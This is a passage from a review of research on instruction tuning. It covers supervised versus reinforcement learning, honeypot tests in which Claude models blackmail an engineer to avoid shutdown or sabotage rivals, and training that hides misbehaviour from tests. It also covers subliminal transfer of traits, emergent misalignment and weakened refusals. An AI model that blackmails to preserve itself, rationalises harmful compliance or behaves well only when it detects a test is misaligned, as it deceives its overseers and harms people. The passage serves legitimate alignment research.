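| Colour of the cards | 23.6 | 13.7 | 41.2 |
| City | 16.7 | 11.1 | 77.8 |

Reinforcement learning still depended on supervised training. When Chu and colleagues skipped the supervised stage in the card game, every run failed, because the base model's responses were rambling and the software couldn't find an answer to reward. Much of the gain seems to have come from letting the model revise its answers after a program checked them. The score under the new card values rose by 5.99 points with ten checks but by only 0.48 with one.

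The fall from 80.8% to 1.3% may have happened because the model kept following the instructions it was trained on, not because it lost its sense of direction. Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, found evidence for this explanation using the card game and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Their Sokoban training examples always called the moves up, down, left and right. When the test prompt renamed them 1, 2, 3 and 4, a tuned Qwen2.5 7B solved no puzzles. When the researchers kept the new prompt but had the scoring program accept the old names, the model solved 93%.

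So the model could still play, but it had learned to ignore the part of the prompt that named the moves. That part stayed the same throughout training, so reading it never reduced the loss. Lin and colleagues fixed this by choosing random words for the moves in each example and explaining in the prompt what they meant. They also tried demonstrations with written reasoning. The table shows the percentage of puzzles that Qwen solved.

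| Training | Original puzzle | Moves renamed as numbers | Moves renamed as random symbols | Larger grid with two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 98 | 0 | 0 | 19 |
| Answers, varied prompts | 91 | 89 | 84 | 9 |
| Reasoning | 100 | 80 | 22 | 28 |
| Reasoning, varied prompts | 100 | 98 | 100 | 40 |
| Reinforcement learning | 90 | 69 | 55 | 10 |

Varied prompts solved the renaming problem but didn't help with harder puzzles, where the model needed training examples that showed the reasoning. This is good evidence that fixed prompts caused most of the apparent memorising. It is weaker evidence that supervised training matches reinforcement learning, because the reasoning came from a Qwen3 model that the researchers had first trained on the same tasks with reinforcement learning. They also didn't test reinforcement learning with varied prompts, and tried only two tasks and two models.

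A model may ignore whatever stays constant in its instruction-tuning data. If every example has the same system prompt, for instance, training does little to teach the model to use system prompts.

### What the 2026 studies add

Several studies in 2026 still favoured reinforcement learning over supervised training. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026), researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on one task in six ways and tested it on others. All three recipes that included supervised training made the model worse than before, and all three that used only reinforcement learning improved it. The supervised versions lost points because they produced gibberish when a test called for an unfamiliar format, which is a real failure but weak evidence of what they understood. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026) reports that reinforcement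 learning helped models combine familiar parts in new ways instead of copying the combinations that were common in training. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) accepts that the gap exists for models that read images, but proposes closing it by filtering the supervised data.

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* that researchers may have stopped training too early to see gains in other skills. They tuned the base model Qwen3 14B on about 20,000 mathematics problems with long written reasoning. After one pass over the data, its mathematics scores had risen a lot, but its scores on other skills had risen little or fallen. After eight passes, its scores had risen from 37.5% to 55.1% on programming, from 44.1% to 63.3% on graduate-level science questions, and from 64.2% to 68.9% on IFEval.

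Repetition mattered more than the number of updates. With 640 updates each, eight passes over 2,500 examples gave 59.9% on the science questions, while one pass over 20,000 gave 46.8%. Data quality and the base model also mattered. Training on short human-written solutions of uneven quality, like those used to test Dynamic Fine-Tuning, lowered the programming score to 20.4%. The reasoning data that helped the larger model gave a 1.7-billion-parameter model little benefit or made it worse.

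Ren and colleagues found that supervised training beat GRPO on all five reasoning benchmarks when both methods used the same problems and number of updates. They don't conclude that supervised training is better in general, because the total computation differed and GRPO is sensitive to the choice of reward.

The same training on long reasoning also made the models comply with more harmful requests. The increase was much smaller when the researchers removed the reasoning but kept the problems and final solutions. The 14-billion-parameter model often rationalised answering, for example by deciding that the request was for educational purposes. It did so in 67.3% of its responses to harmful requests, compared with 31.0% after training without the long reasoning and 6.3% before training. Ren and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to keep looking for ways around obstacles, including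 its own refusals. If so, the training generalised very well, but in a way that nobody intended.

### Teaching Claude Why

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, examined whether a model behaves well when it has something to gain from behaving badly, which puzzles and exam questions can't show. Anthropic had earlier found that models from several developers, including its own Claude 4 family, would sometimes blackmail an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. The study used three tests of this kind, known as honeypots because each one tempts the model. In them, the model could blackmail the engineer, sabotage a rival's research or frame someone for a crime.

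They attribute the failures mainly to a gap in Claude 4's safety training, which consisted mostly of ordinary chat, whereas the honeypots had the model work as an agent with tools. They suggest that in an unfamiliar setting the model falls back on pretraining and continues the scenario as a dramatic story about an AI. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when a scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, which supports this explanation. Hewitt and colleagues' poetry-trained model also fell back on pretraining, but it just produced sensible prose.

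The researchers had Claude generate tens of thousands of honeypot scenarios and kept about 10,000 transcripts in which it resisted the temptation to misbehave. Training Sonnet 4 on these transcripts lowered its average rate of misaligned choices only from 22% to 15%, even though every transcript showed the right choice in a situation much like the test.

They then generated new responses with instructions added to the system prompt about being transparent, opposing deception and leaving final decisions to people, and deleted these instructions before training. The model still refused to misbehave, but now it also explained its ethical reasons. In one transcript made without the added instructions, it analyses its goals at length and then rejects sabotage in a sentence, whereas in one made with them, it works through its obligations and looks for a proper way to raise its objection. Training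 on the best set of such responses brought the rate down to about 3%.

| Training data for Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misaligned choices |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | 22% |
| Honeypots, good choices | 30 million | 15% |
| Honeypots, good choices with ethical reasons | about 30 million | 3% |
| The same, larger set | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users about their own dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

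In the last dataset, which contains no honeypots, a user describes a dilemma and Claude gives advice, without tools and with nothing of its own at stake. In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks how much of the network automatic defences should be able to affect without human approval. Claude declines to pick a number, asks what caused an earlier automated blackout, and suggests automating only the steps that are easy to reverse. This dataset performed as well as the larger honeypot set with about one twenty-eighth of the tokens.

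The researchers made it in six steps:

1. Divide Anthropic's constitution for Claude into sections.
2. Generate scenarios in which a user needs help with a difficult problem and the stakes are moderately high.
3. Have Claude draft the prompt.
4. Have Claude review the draft and improve it.
5. Generate a response, using a system prompt that encourages the model to follow the constitution.
6. Show Claude the whole conversation and the relevant section of the constitution, and have it rewrite the response to fit the section as closely as possible.

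Leaving out step 4 raised the rate of misaligned choices to 2%, an increase within the margin of error. Leaving out step 6, the final rewrite, raised it to 19%, almost as high as with no training. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that models learn more from the reasons for good behaviour than from the behaviour alone. Their results fit this explanation, but rewriting a response can change its tone, detail and advice as well as its reasons. The ablation doesn't show which of these changes lowered the rate of misaligned choices.

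### Why training on the test can hide a problem

A blackmail test is useful because it represents many situations that nobody has tested. If a model misbehaves in 20% of difficult situations, both in the test and elsewhere, the test score is a good estimate of the wider problem. But if the developer then trains the model on scenarios like those in the test, the score might fall to 1% while the rate elsewhere falls only to 18%. The developer could then no longer use the score to estimate how often the model misbehaves in untested situations.

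Something like this seems to have happened with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on artificial honeypots. Its blackmail rate was near zero, but in situations far from its training data it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or the Claude 4.6 models. In the experiments on Sonnet 4, the model trained on advice also did best overall on a broader automated assessment of misaligned behaviour, ahead of the models trained on either honeypot set.

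A low honeypot score is therefore stronger evidence when the training data contains nothing like a honeypot. It still isn't completely independent, though. Kutasov and colleagues say that trying many versions of their datasets was one of the most important parts of the work, and choosing the version with the best score mildly fits the data to the test. The broader assessment is a useful check on this.

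### Documents before demonstrations

Kutasov and colleagues also tried to change the model's default behaviour. Before any chat training, they trained base models on machine-written documents about Claude's constitution, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts, and on stories about AIs that behave well. None of the stories targeted blackmail, and many were about ordinary difficult conversations. Training on a large set of documents and stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Models learned the constitution's contents less well from versions of the documents rewritten as questions and answers.

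Kutasov and colleagues tested whether later training would undo the improvement, using four versions of a smaller Claude model. One had only ordinary supervised training. The other three learned first from the documents and then from ordinary examples, demonstrations of harmless behaviour, and answers about the model's values, respectively. All four then went through reinforcement learning. The benefits of the documents and of good demonstrations persisted throughout. This was a favourable test, however, because the rewards were for harmless behaviour. The researchers don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its rewards encourage cheating.

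In a related experiment, the researchers made the reinforcement learning more varied by adding tool descriptions to ordinary chat requests and using a wider range of system prompts. The tools were of no use for these requests, but honeypot scores improved faster, perhaps because tools no longer appeared only in the test.

*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of whether demonstrations determine how a model generalises. The researchers found that the same demonstrations can lead to different behaviour on new requests. During midtraining, a stage between pretraining and instruction tuning, they trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B on documents that gave different reasons for the same cheese preferences, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. One set based the preferences on affordability and the other on fondness for American things. Both copies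 then had identical supervised training on the preferences. Afterwards, the copy given the affordability documents tended to choose cheaper items in subjects such as art and transport, while the other took more pro-American positions on political questions.

They then applied the method to agents that discover they may be replaced and have the chance to prevent it by causing harm. Their spec explained why fear of termination can distort judgement, drawing partly on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The demonstrations were single-turn conversations. The table gives the average rate of misaligned behaviour.

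| Model | Before | Demonstrations with written reasoning | Documents, then demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |
| Qwen3 32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |

With up to 80,000 demonstrations, written reasoning caught up with documents on Qwen3, and the results for both methods were close to zero. Documents may therefore mainly reduce the number of demonstrations a developer needs, though a harder test might still show a difference between the two methods.

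Li and colleagues also compared ways of writing the spec, on which OpenAI and Anthropic differ. They started with five rules and added either explanations of the values behind them or more detailed subrules, at equal length. Both additions reduced misaligned behaviour, but explanations did more to stop the model from reinterpreting a safety rule to justify harm. On Qwen2.5, the rate of this failure fell from 20% with the rules alone to 12% with subrules and 2% with explanations.

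### How easily the effect comes undone

OpenAI had less success with documents. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, describes training a model similar to o4-mini on about 340 million tokens of fiction and articles about AIs that behave well. A second copy was trained on documents about AIs that behave badly. The two differed on questions close to the documents, but mostly not on more realistic chat tests, and on agent tasks neither differed significantly from a model trained on neither set. These documents described fictional AIs instead of explaining the model's own principles, so the result doesn't contradict Anthropic's, but it does show that training on documents about good behaviour isn't always enough to improve a model's behaviour in new situations.

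Baines and colleagues tested whether trained behaviour carries over using models that assign crews to trading ships in an invented world. They trained some models on documents about a charter with rules for choosing a crew fairly, and others on documents about maximising profit. They then trained all the models on 8,192 demonstrations in which following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice. In test cases where the two conflicted, the version of GLM-4.5-Air trained on the charter documents followed the charter 90% of the time. When the researchers replaced 164 of the demonstrations (2%) with ones that favoured profit over the charter, that figure dropped to 13%.

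The 164 demonstrations were the only ones that distinguished between the two motives, and all of them pointed to profit. The other 98% fitted both motives. Real datasets probably contain sloppy examples too, so a developer who uses documents to resolve ambiguity in the good examples could lose the benefit because of a few bad ones. In ordinary conversation, the two charter models showed similar knowledge of the charter and similar support for it, so a developer who only chatted with them would have missed the change.

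Models only partly followed rules that the demonstrations left out. In another experiment, all the demonstrations followed the charter but illustrated only five of its seven clauses. GLM-4.5-Air learned those five fully. It followed the other two 53% of the time if it had been given the charter documents and 19% if it hadn't. The benefit shrank when the documents described these two clauses but didn't show anyone applying them. Baines and colleagues mostly ran each condition once, and their settings are simple, but they got a similar result with an invented programming language, where fine-tuning on some of the rules made models less likely to follow the rest.

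de la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, tested Anthropic's claim about reasons on a much simpler behaviour. They trained Qwen3 4B on mathematics answers with the final result in a box, then asked it other kinds of question. It boxed 10.3% of those answers. When each training response began by stating that the model always boxes its final answer, the figure rose to 94.5%.

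However, an irrelevant opening sentence, "This is one question from a larger set of problems", raised it to 62.5%, which the researchers can't explain. Some of the benefit of giving reasons may therefore have little to do with their content. More explicit reasons also strengthened a model's tendency to argue against its own shutdown, so the technique can spread bad behaviour as well as good.

They then took two versions of Qwen3 32B that Li and colleagues had released and trained them further on ordinary requests, using the model's own answers. Nothing in this data encouraged misconduct. At its worst point, the version with only supervised alignment training had lost 88% of its improvement on tests in which an agent could leak data or let someone die, compared with 39% for the version that had also been trained on the documents. These are single runs, so the exact figures could easily change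 if the experiment were repeated.

The order of training also mattered. Training on alignment demonstrations written by Claude had lowered Qwen's score on graduate-level science questions. When de la Fuente and Conmy mixed in Qwen's own answers to ordinary requests from the start, the model recovered most of this loss and kept the trained behaviour. When they added the same kind of answers afterwards, the science score recovered but the trained behaviour faded.

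### The state of the second premise

Premise 2 holds reasonably well for new wordings and familiar kinds of task when the prompts are varied, the demonstrations are good and the base model is capable. A developer can check all three conditions.

Trained behaviour can carry over to new kinds of situation if the rest of the training supports it, but examples of the behaviour are not always enough. The cheese experiment shows that identical examples can produce different behaviour, and the honeypot experiment shows that training on thousands of correct choices may barely improve a model's choices in similar scenarios. Whether behaviour carries over depends on the documents the model was trained on beforehand, the reasons given in the examples and the training that follows, so nobody can predict it from the instruction data alone.

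The evidence for this better version is promising but narrow. The largest gains come from Anthropic's models and from a project in its fellowship programme, although *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI also achieved gains beyond the training domains by rewarding beneficial traits. The honeypots are contrived, and a model might behave well because it recognises a test. AI models also did much of the filtering and grading, and an AI judge may overrate responses that talk about ethics. Since making progress on the original blackmail tests, Anthropic has found concerning behaviour in new simulated deployments.

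## What else models pick up from the training examples

Instruction tuning can also teach a model things nobody intended. Premise 3 is that a tuned model picks up nothing harmful from its examples, and the best argument for it is that people can read the examples and delete the bad ones. This works for a response that is plainly rude or false, but less well for a pattern spread across thousands of responses that each look fine.

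### Accidental associations

Developers assemble instruction data from many smaller datasets, each made for its own purpose. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) argues that models learn accidental features of these datasets along with the intended lessons. When asked whether 5 + 8 = 13, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5 + 8 = 13. Claude Opus 4.5 treated a parent's message about accidentally locking a child in a room as a riddle.

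Murray and colleagues found these cases with an automated search. A language model writes prompts with randomly combined features, such as formal vocabulary or a demand for a yes-or-no answer. An AI judge scores the responses for one kind of failure, such as contradicting the user without reason. The next round favours the features that appeared in the worst cases. The search found failures in every model they tested, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 and Grok 4.1. Because the search looks for failures, it doesn't show how often users run into them. However, rewording the prompts made most of the failures only slightly less common.

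The companies behind these models don't publish their training data, so Murray and colleagues looked for causes in the open Tülu 3 data. About 250 of its roughly 940,000 examples answer questions such as when James Watt invented the aeroplane, and correctly reply that he didn't. The tuned model wrongly denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. All 250 answers were right, so a reviewer would have had no reason to delete any of them, but questions in this form were nearly always paired with a denial. Removing the examples, or adding some about true inventions, reduced the error, and the model still rejected more than 90% of the false claims.

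Another of Tülu 3's datasets contains mathematics problems, many written in LaTeX notation, and 65% of its responses use a Python library for algebra. Tülu 3 can't run Python, so it sometimes writes the code and makes up the result. When the researchers added LaTeX to other mathematics questions without changing their meaning, the model used the library 50% more often and got fewer answers right. The habit remained after reinforcement learning on mathematics.

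### Opinions

Datasets meant to teach general helpfulness can also change the opinions a model expresses. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tuned two base models from the Llama 3 family and two from Qwen3, all with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on either WildChat or Alpaca. At intervals during training, they asked each model 550 questions, 50 on each of 11 topics such as immigration and abortion. GPT-4o estimated the probability that each response supported the topic, opposed it or was neutral.

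Let *v*(*s*) be the average probability of stance *s* on a topic. Bhatia and colleagues measure how far and how fast it moves:

drift magnitude = *v*(*s*) at the end of training − *v*(*s*) at the start

drift time = training steps until *v*(*s*) is close to its peak or low point / total training steps

Here "close" means within the 95% confidence interval. On immigration, training on WildChat raised the smaller Llama model's probability of a neutral response by 0.38, with a drift time of 0.09, so the change was nearly complete after 9% of the training. Training the same model on Alpaca raised the probability of a neutral response by only 0.01 and the probability of a supportive one by 0.15.

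The models were picking up the slant of the data. Among examples related to the test questions, GPT-4o classed 72.3% of WildChat's as neutral and 67% of Alpaca's as supportive. ChatGPT, which wrote WildChat's responses, often avoided taking sides. A model that copies this may have acquired a value or just a cautious way of answering, but either way its users get different answers on immigration. Neither slant is obviously harmful, but the people who made these datasets were trying to teach models to follow instructions and probably never decided what a model should say about immigration.

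Bhatia and colleagues then applied three preference optimisation methods, using two popular datasets. They call the further drift minimal, which is a little too strong, since one method raised support on climate change by 0.27. Still, the stances mostly stayed where supervised training had put them, probably because the preferred and rejected responses in these datasets usually take the same position and differ in tone or length. The comparisons therefore contain little information about which position to take.

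To test this explanation, the researchers made 9,453 pairs in which one response supported a position and the other opposed it. When the supportive response was preferred, DPO, which trains directly on the pairs without a reward model, raised support for immigration by 0.53, and a related method called SimPO raised it by 0.15. PPO left support unchanged because it penalizes the model for moving away from the supervised model. Weakening that penalty allowed more drift. When the preferred responses opposed immigration, DPO moved the model only partway toward that position. Later training can therefore change a model's opinions, but only if the data contain a clear contrast and the algorithm allows the model to move.

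### How much supervised training explains in Gemini

In June 2026, Google DeepMind reported a similar result for models in commercial use. Its interpretability team took versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had only been pretrained, and gave them Gemini's supervised training but no reinforcement learning. Their scores were "remarkably similar" to those of the production versions on tests that included ethical dilemmas, harmful requests, harmless requests that look harmful, a programming task that offered a chance to cheat, and 50,000 anonymised user prompts.

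The team concludes that most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties come from pretraining and supervised training together. This surprised them, and they warn that it may not hold for other companies' models or later versions of Gemini. The finding also doesn't show that reinforcement learning has no effect on safety. If the teacher models that wrote Gemini's supervised data were trained with reinforcement learning, their responses may have passed its effects on to Gemini.

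### Why deleting examples may not remove a trait

When supervised data causes a bad trait, deleting the examples that show it often works surprisingly poorly. Google DeepMind found this in a follow-up and tried to work out why.

The team studied three traits of Gemini. The first is date confusion, where the model doubts that the year is 2026 when asked to summarise a document from that year. The second is expressing negative emotion when a user repeatedly tells it that it is wrong. The third is blackmail, in a version of the contrived scenario from the previous section.

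One experiment used 10,000 random prompts from the Olmo 3 training data and four sets of responses to them. One set was Olmo's own data, which came from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. The other three came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1. The Gemini 3 Flash base model was then trained on each set separately, so the student and the prompts stayed the same and only the teacher differed.

Date confusion and blackmail persisted when Gemini was the teacher, but not when the responses came from Olmo's data. Students of Kimi and GLM also tended to resemble their teachers on these traits. Negative emotion, by contrast, fell when the team switched from Gemini's usual prompts to Olmo's, whichever teacher wrote the responses.

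The team next looked for the prompts responsible for each behavior. For date confusion, they picked the 734 prompts where either Gemini's or Olmo's response mentioned a date. For blackmail, they picked the 540 where either response involved role-play. They then replaced or deleted only these examples.

| Responses to the selected prompts | Responses to all other prompts | Trait after training |
|---|---|---|
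| Gemini's | Olmo's | Present |
| Deleted | Olmo's | Hardly changed from training on Olmo's data alone |
| Olmo's | Gemini's | Absent |
| Deleted | Gemini's | Hardly changed from training on Gemini's data alone |

The last two rows matter most to a developer. Replacing 5% to 7% of Gemini's responses removed the trait, while deleting the same examples barely helped. This is plausibly because deletion leaves the student with no example of how to behave in those situations, so it does whatever fits the rest of Gemini's data, while a replacement shows it something else to do. A developer who finds a model doubting the date should therefore add examples that accept the date, instead of just cutting the ones that don't.

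The team considered several explanations for how the traits got through:

- The traits might be fixed in pretraining. This can't be the main cause of date confusion or blackmail, because the same base model mostly lost them when it learned from other teachers.
- The prompts might cause the traits, either because some are odd or because they leave the right behaviour unclear. This also fails for date confusion and blackmail, since the prompts never changed. It may be part of the explanation for negative emotion.
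- The student might infer from the data that it is Gemini and adopt everything it associates with Gemini. The three traits responded differently to the same changes, which counts against any simple version of this.
- The student might infer a general character from the responses, including traits that no remaining example shows. The results are compatible with this.
- Some responses might contain mild forms of the trait that the filter missed. The results are compatible with this too.

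Blackmail was especially easy to bring back. Adding Gemini's responses to 89 prompts, in a set where Gemini or Olmo had refused, increased blackmail even though those responses made up less than 1% of the data. The team suspects that Gemini's responses pass on a tendency to role-play, which then leads to blackmail in a scenario that resembles fiction. If so, a filter that searched for blackmail would have found nothing to remove. These results are informal, and blackmail in an artificial test is weak evidence of what Gemini does for its users. Date confusion is less dramatic but better evidence of a practical problem, because people ask models to summarise recent documents.

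### Subliminal learning

In subliminal learning, a student model acquires a teacher model's trait from data unrelated to the trait. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, used a system prompt to make a version of GPT-4.1 favour owls, then had it continue lists of numbers. They removed any response that contained anything other than numbers and trained a fresh copy of the model on the rest. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%.

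Harmful traits could pass between models in the same way. The researchers trained a teacher to behave badly, had it solve school mathematics problems, and kept only solutions that were correct and showed no sign of bad behaviour. After training on these solutions, the student still gave misaligned answers to neutral questions about 8% of the time, including some that recommended murder, compared with under 1% for students of ordinary teachers.

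The effect depended on the student and teacher having the same base model, or ones that behaved very similarly. Cloud and colleagues have a mathematical explanation for this. Suppose the two start with identical parameters and a small training step changes the teacher's by Δ(teacher). If the student then takes a small step towards imitating the teacher's outputs, on any inputs at all, its own change satisfies

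Δ(student) · Δ(teacher) ≥ 0

The student therefore never moves away from the teacher, and except in a rare borderline case it moves partly in the same direction. This holds whether the inputs are numbers, code or random noise. But the theorem covers only a single small step, so it doesn't predict how strong the effect will be after a full training run.

In practice the effect seems fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied open models, mainly Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B. The effect appeared with LoRA at some ranks but vanished when they trained all the parameters. It also depended on the system prompt. A Qwen model trained on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when the system prompt was the same as in training, but in 12.9% when there was none. Without training on the numbers,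 the figure was 8.9%. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its tuning service works, so outsiders can't tell whether the same limits apply to the GPT results.

Other attempts to replicate the finding are consistent with this. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) confirms the effect but reports that its strength varies with the trait, task and model, and that Ministral doesn't show it at all. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) finds no transfer between OLMo and Qwen in either direction.

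Subliminal learning probably doesn't explain Gemini's inherited traits, because Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash started from different parameters. But traits can pass between model families through ordinary text. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) cites work in which a teacher model's sentiment toward a subject passed to student models from other families through a standard instruction dataset, even after the researchers had paraphrased all of it. Using a teacher from another company therefore reduces the risk from hidden signals like those in number sequences, but it doesn't stop traits from passing through ordinary text.

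### False statements from true examples

A true training example can still make a model less truthful. If a response states a fact that the model didn't learn in pretraining, training on it teaches the model to state things it has no basis for. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this leads the model to make up other facts.

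They used short factual questions, such as where a place is or who founded an organisation, and a base model from Google's PaLM 2 family. To find out which questions the model could already answer, they tried each one many times with different worked examples in the prompt. If the model never gave the right answer, they classed the fact as unknown. They then tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on other questions.

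The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Once it did learn them, it got more of the test questions wrong. A simple formula fits the results well, explaining 86% of the variation:

accuracy ≈ 36.9 + 7.3*K* − 8.3*U*

*K* and *U* are the numbers of known and unknown examples that the model has learned, each as a share of the whole dataset. Suppose half the examples are unknown. If training stops when the model has learned 90% of the known examples and 10% of the unknown ones, *K* = 0.45 and *U* = 0.05, and the predicted accuracy is 39.8%. If training continues until the model has learned every example, *K* and *U* are both 0.5 and the predicted accuracy drops to 36.4%.

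Most worryingly, training on unknown facts alone made the model worse at using knowledge it already had. On test questions the base model had answered correctly every time, accuracy was 95.6% after a short run and 55.8% after 50 passes over the data.

Stopping training early avoided most of the damage, as did removing the examples with facts the model didn't know. Training on facts the model sometimes got right gave higher overall accuracy (43.6%) than training only on facts it always got right (40.5%).

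Fifty passes is far more than the two typical for a general assistant, so ordinary instruction tuning probably does less harm than the extreme figures suggest. The experiment also used only one model and one-line answers, but later work supports the basic finding. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes a study in which newly learned answers became more likely even in unrelated contexts. In another study, models answered unfamiliar questions by imitating the responses paired with unfamiliar examples in training. This suggests that admissions of ignorance are useful training data when the model doesn't know the answer, so filters that remove them, like Evol-Instruct's, may do harm.

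The finding also complicates Xue and colleagues' advice to keep training until a model learns its rare examples. If an example is rare because it contains an obscure fact, making the model learn that example could reduce its accuracy elsewhere.

### Weaker refusals after harmless training

Many companies take a model that already refuses dangerous requests and tune it further for their own purposes. In 2023, Qi and colleagues showed that tuning on a few harmful examples could undo a model's safety training, and that tuning on even harmless data weakened it somewhat.

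Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Picky LLMs and Unreliable RMs*, looked for the features of harmless data that affect a model's safety. They used LoRA to tune three small open chat models on several datasets without harmful content, then asked each model 5,000 harmful questions. The table shows the percentage of unsafe responses.

| Further training | Llama 3 | Mistral | Qwen2 |
|---|---|---|---|
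| None | 4.4 | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Medical questions | 15.3 | 41.2 | 11.1 |
| The same medical data, with answers as structured lists | 4.5 | 37.7 | 6.3 |
| Questions about Singapore's culture | 4.1 | 21.7 | 4.4 |

Reformatting the medical answers nearly eliminated the damage to Llama 3 but did little for Mistral. Li and colleagues think that models retain their refusals better when the new answers look like those from their earlier training. A tuned Llama model did the reformatting, so the reformatted answers may have been more familiar in other ways too.

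The Singapore data did little damage, partly because thousands of its answers include a reminder that the speaker is an AI. In a version of the data with the medical data's formatting, Llama 3 gave unsafe responses 3.1% of the time with the reminders and 39.3% without them. The reminders seem to have kept the model in the role where it had learned to refuse. Instructions that gave the model another role had less consistent effects. The datasets contained no dangerous content, so checking them for it would not have revealed any of this.

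The wording of ordinary requests can have a similar effect. In *When Style Breaks Safety*, Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025) tested 36 released models on harmful requests with and without phrases that only specify the style of the answer. Thirty-two complied more often with the phrase. In the OLMo family, whose training data is public, the phrases that led to compliance were also more common in the instruction data. The models may have learned that requests phrased in these ways are harmless, because such requests were always harmless in training.

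Xiao and colleagues supported this explanation by tuning Llama 3.1 8B on 1,000 harmless examples in a single style. The model became more likely to comply with harmful requests in that style than in others. Adding a small number of refusals in the same style largely prevented this and worked better than five existing defences. As with the inventors in Tülu 3's data, the model needed examples of both kinds to learn that the form of a request doesn't determine the right response.

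### Emergent misalignment

Weaker refusals make a model more willing to help someone who wants to do harm, whereas in emergent misalignment the model itself suggests harm to people who didn't ask for it. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with code that contained undisclosed security flaws. The tuned model then gave misaligned answers to 20% of a set of unrelated questions, such as praising Nazi ideology or saying that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions, and GPT-4.1 reached about 50% after the same training.

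The apparent intent behind the code seems to matter more than the code itself. When Betley and colleagues changed the requests so that users explicitly asked for insecure code, such as for teaching, training on the same responses did not have this effect on the standard questions. One interpretation is that training a model to deceive users about code makes a generally malicious character more likely. Betley and colleagues also found the effect in a base model, so it doesn't depend on earlier post-training.

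How common this is depends on the model and the test. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced the result in GPT-4o, but only two of 12 open models showed it consistently across repeated training runs. Those two, Qwen3 235B and the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek V3.1, were among the largest. They also point out that the original researchers chose their eight main questions because the answers were interesting, and that the rate was only 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites another study of open models that found rates well below 1%.

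The broadest comparison so far is from November 2026. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, trained eight open models on 13 datasets known to cause the effect and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour separately. They left out test questions on the same subject as the training data. For a behaviour whose rate goes from *r* to *r*′, their score is

(*r*′ − *r*) / (1 − *r*)

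A rise from 20% to 60% scores 0.5, because it covers half of the possible increase. Average scores ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8 27B to 0.565 for Ministral 3 14B. Models trained on the same prompts with good responses scored close to zero, so the bad responses caused the higher scores. Ministral's score may be somewhat inflated, because training also made it less capable. Qwen3.8's score may be near zero partly because its unusual architecture let LoRA adjust less of the network.

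Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship with model size, which seems to contradict Schreiber and Goldstein. But their largest model had 70 billion parameters, while the consistent cases in the earlier study all had more than 200 billion. The newer study also used many kinds of data besides insecure code. Averaged over its eight models, insecure code produced no misaligned answers on Betley and colleagues' eight questions, but it increased discrimination, with a score of 0.18. The usual single score would not have shown this increase. Deception rose in every model, though it was already common before training.

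### Remedies for emergent misalignment

Researchers disagree about whether stopping training early is enough to prevent misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein found that misalignment usually appeared after a model had mostly learned its task. In five of seven affected runs, stopping before misalignment appeared preserved at least 90% of the improvement on the task. Betley and colleagues were more doubtful because, in their experiments on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, task performance was still improving when misalignment appeared. Developers can stop at the right moment only if they test for misalignment during training, and they may not do so if they think the data is harmless.

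Three other remedies are to mix the bad data with good data, train on good data afterwards, or add a statement to the training prompts that makes the bad behaviour acceptable in context. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found that all three reduced or eliminated misalignment in standard tests, but the models could still behave badly when a prompt resembled the original training data. The remedies reduced misalignment on such prompts too, but by less. Training on the model's own responses, or including written reasoning, reduced the remaining misalignment but did not eliminate it.

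Dubiński and colleagues call their experiments small-scale and artificial, but their first remedy closely resembles normal practice, in which a few bad examples end up among many good ones. A developer who tests a model trained on such a mix with ordinary questions might see no problem.

### The state of the third premise

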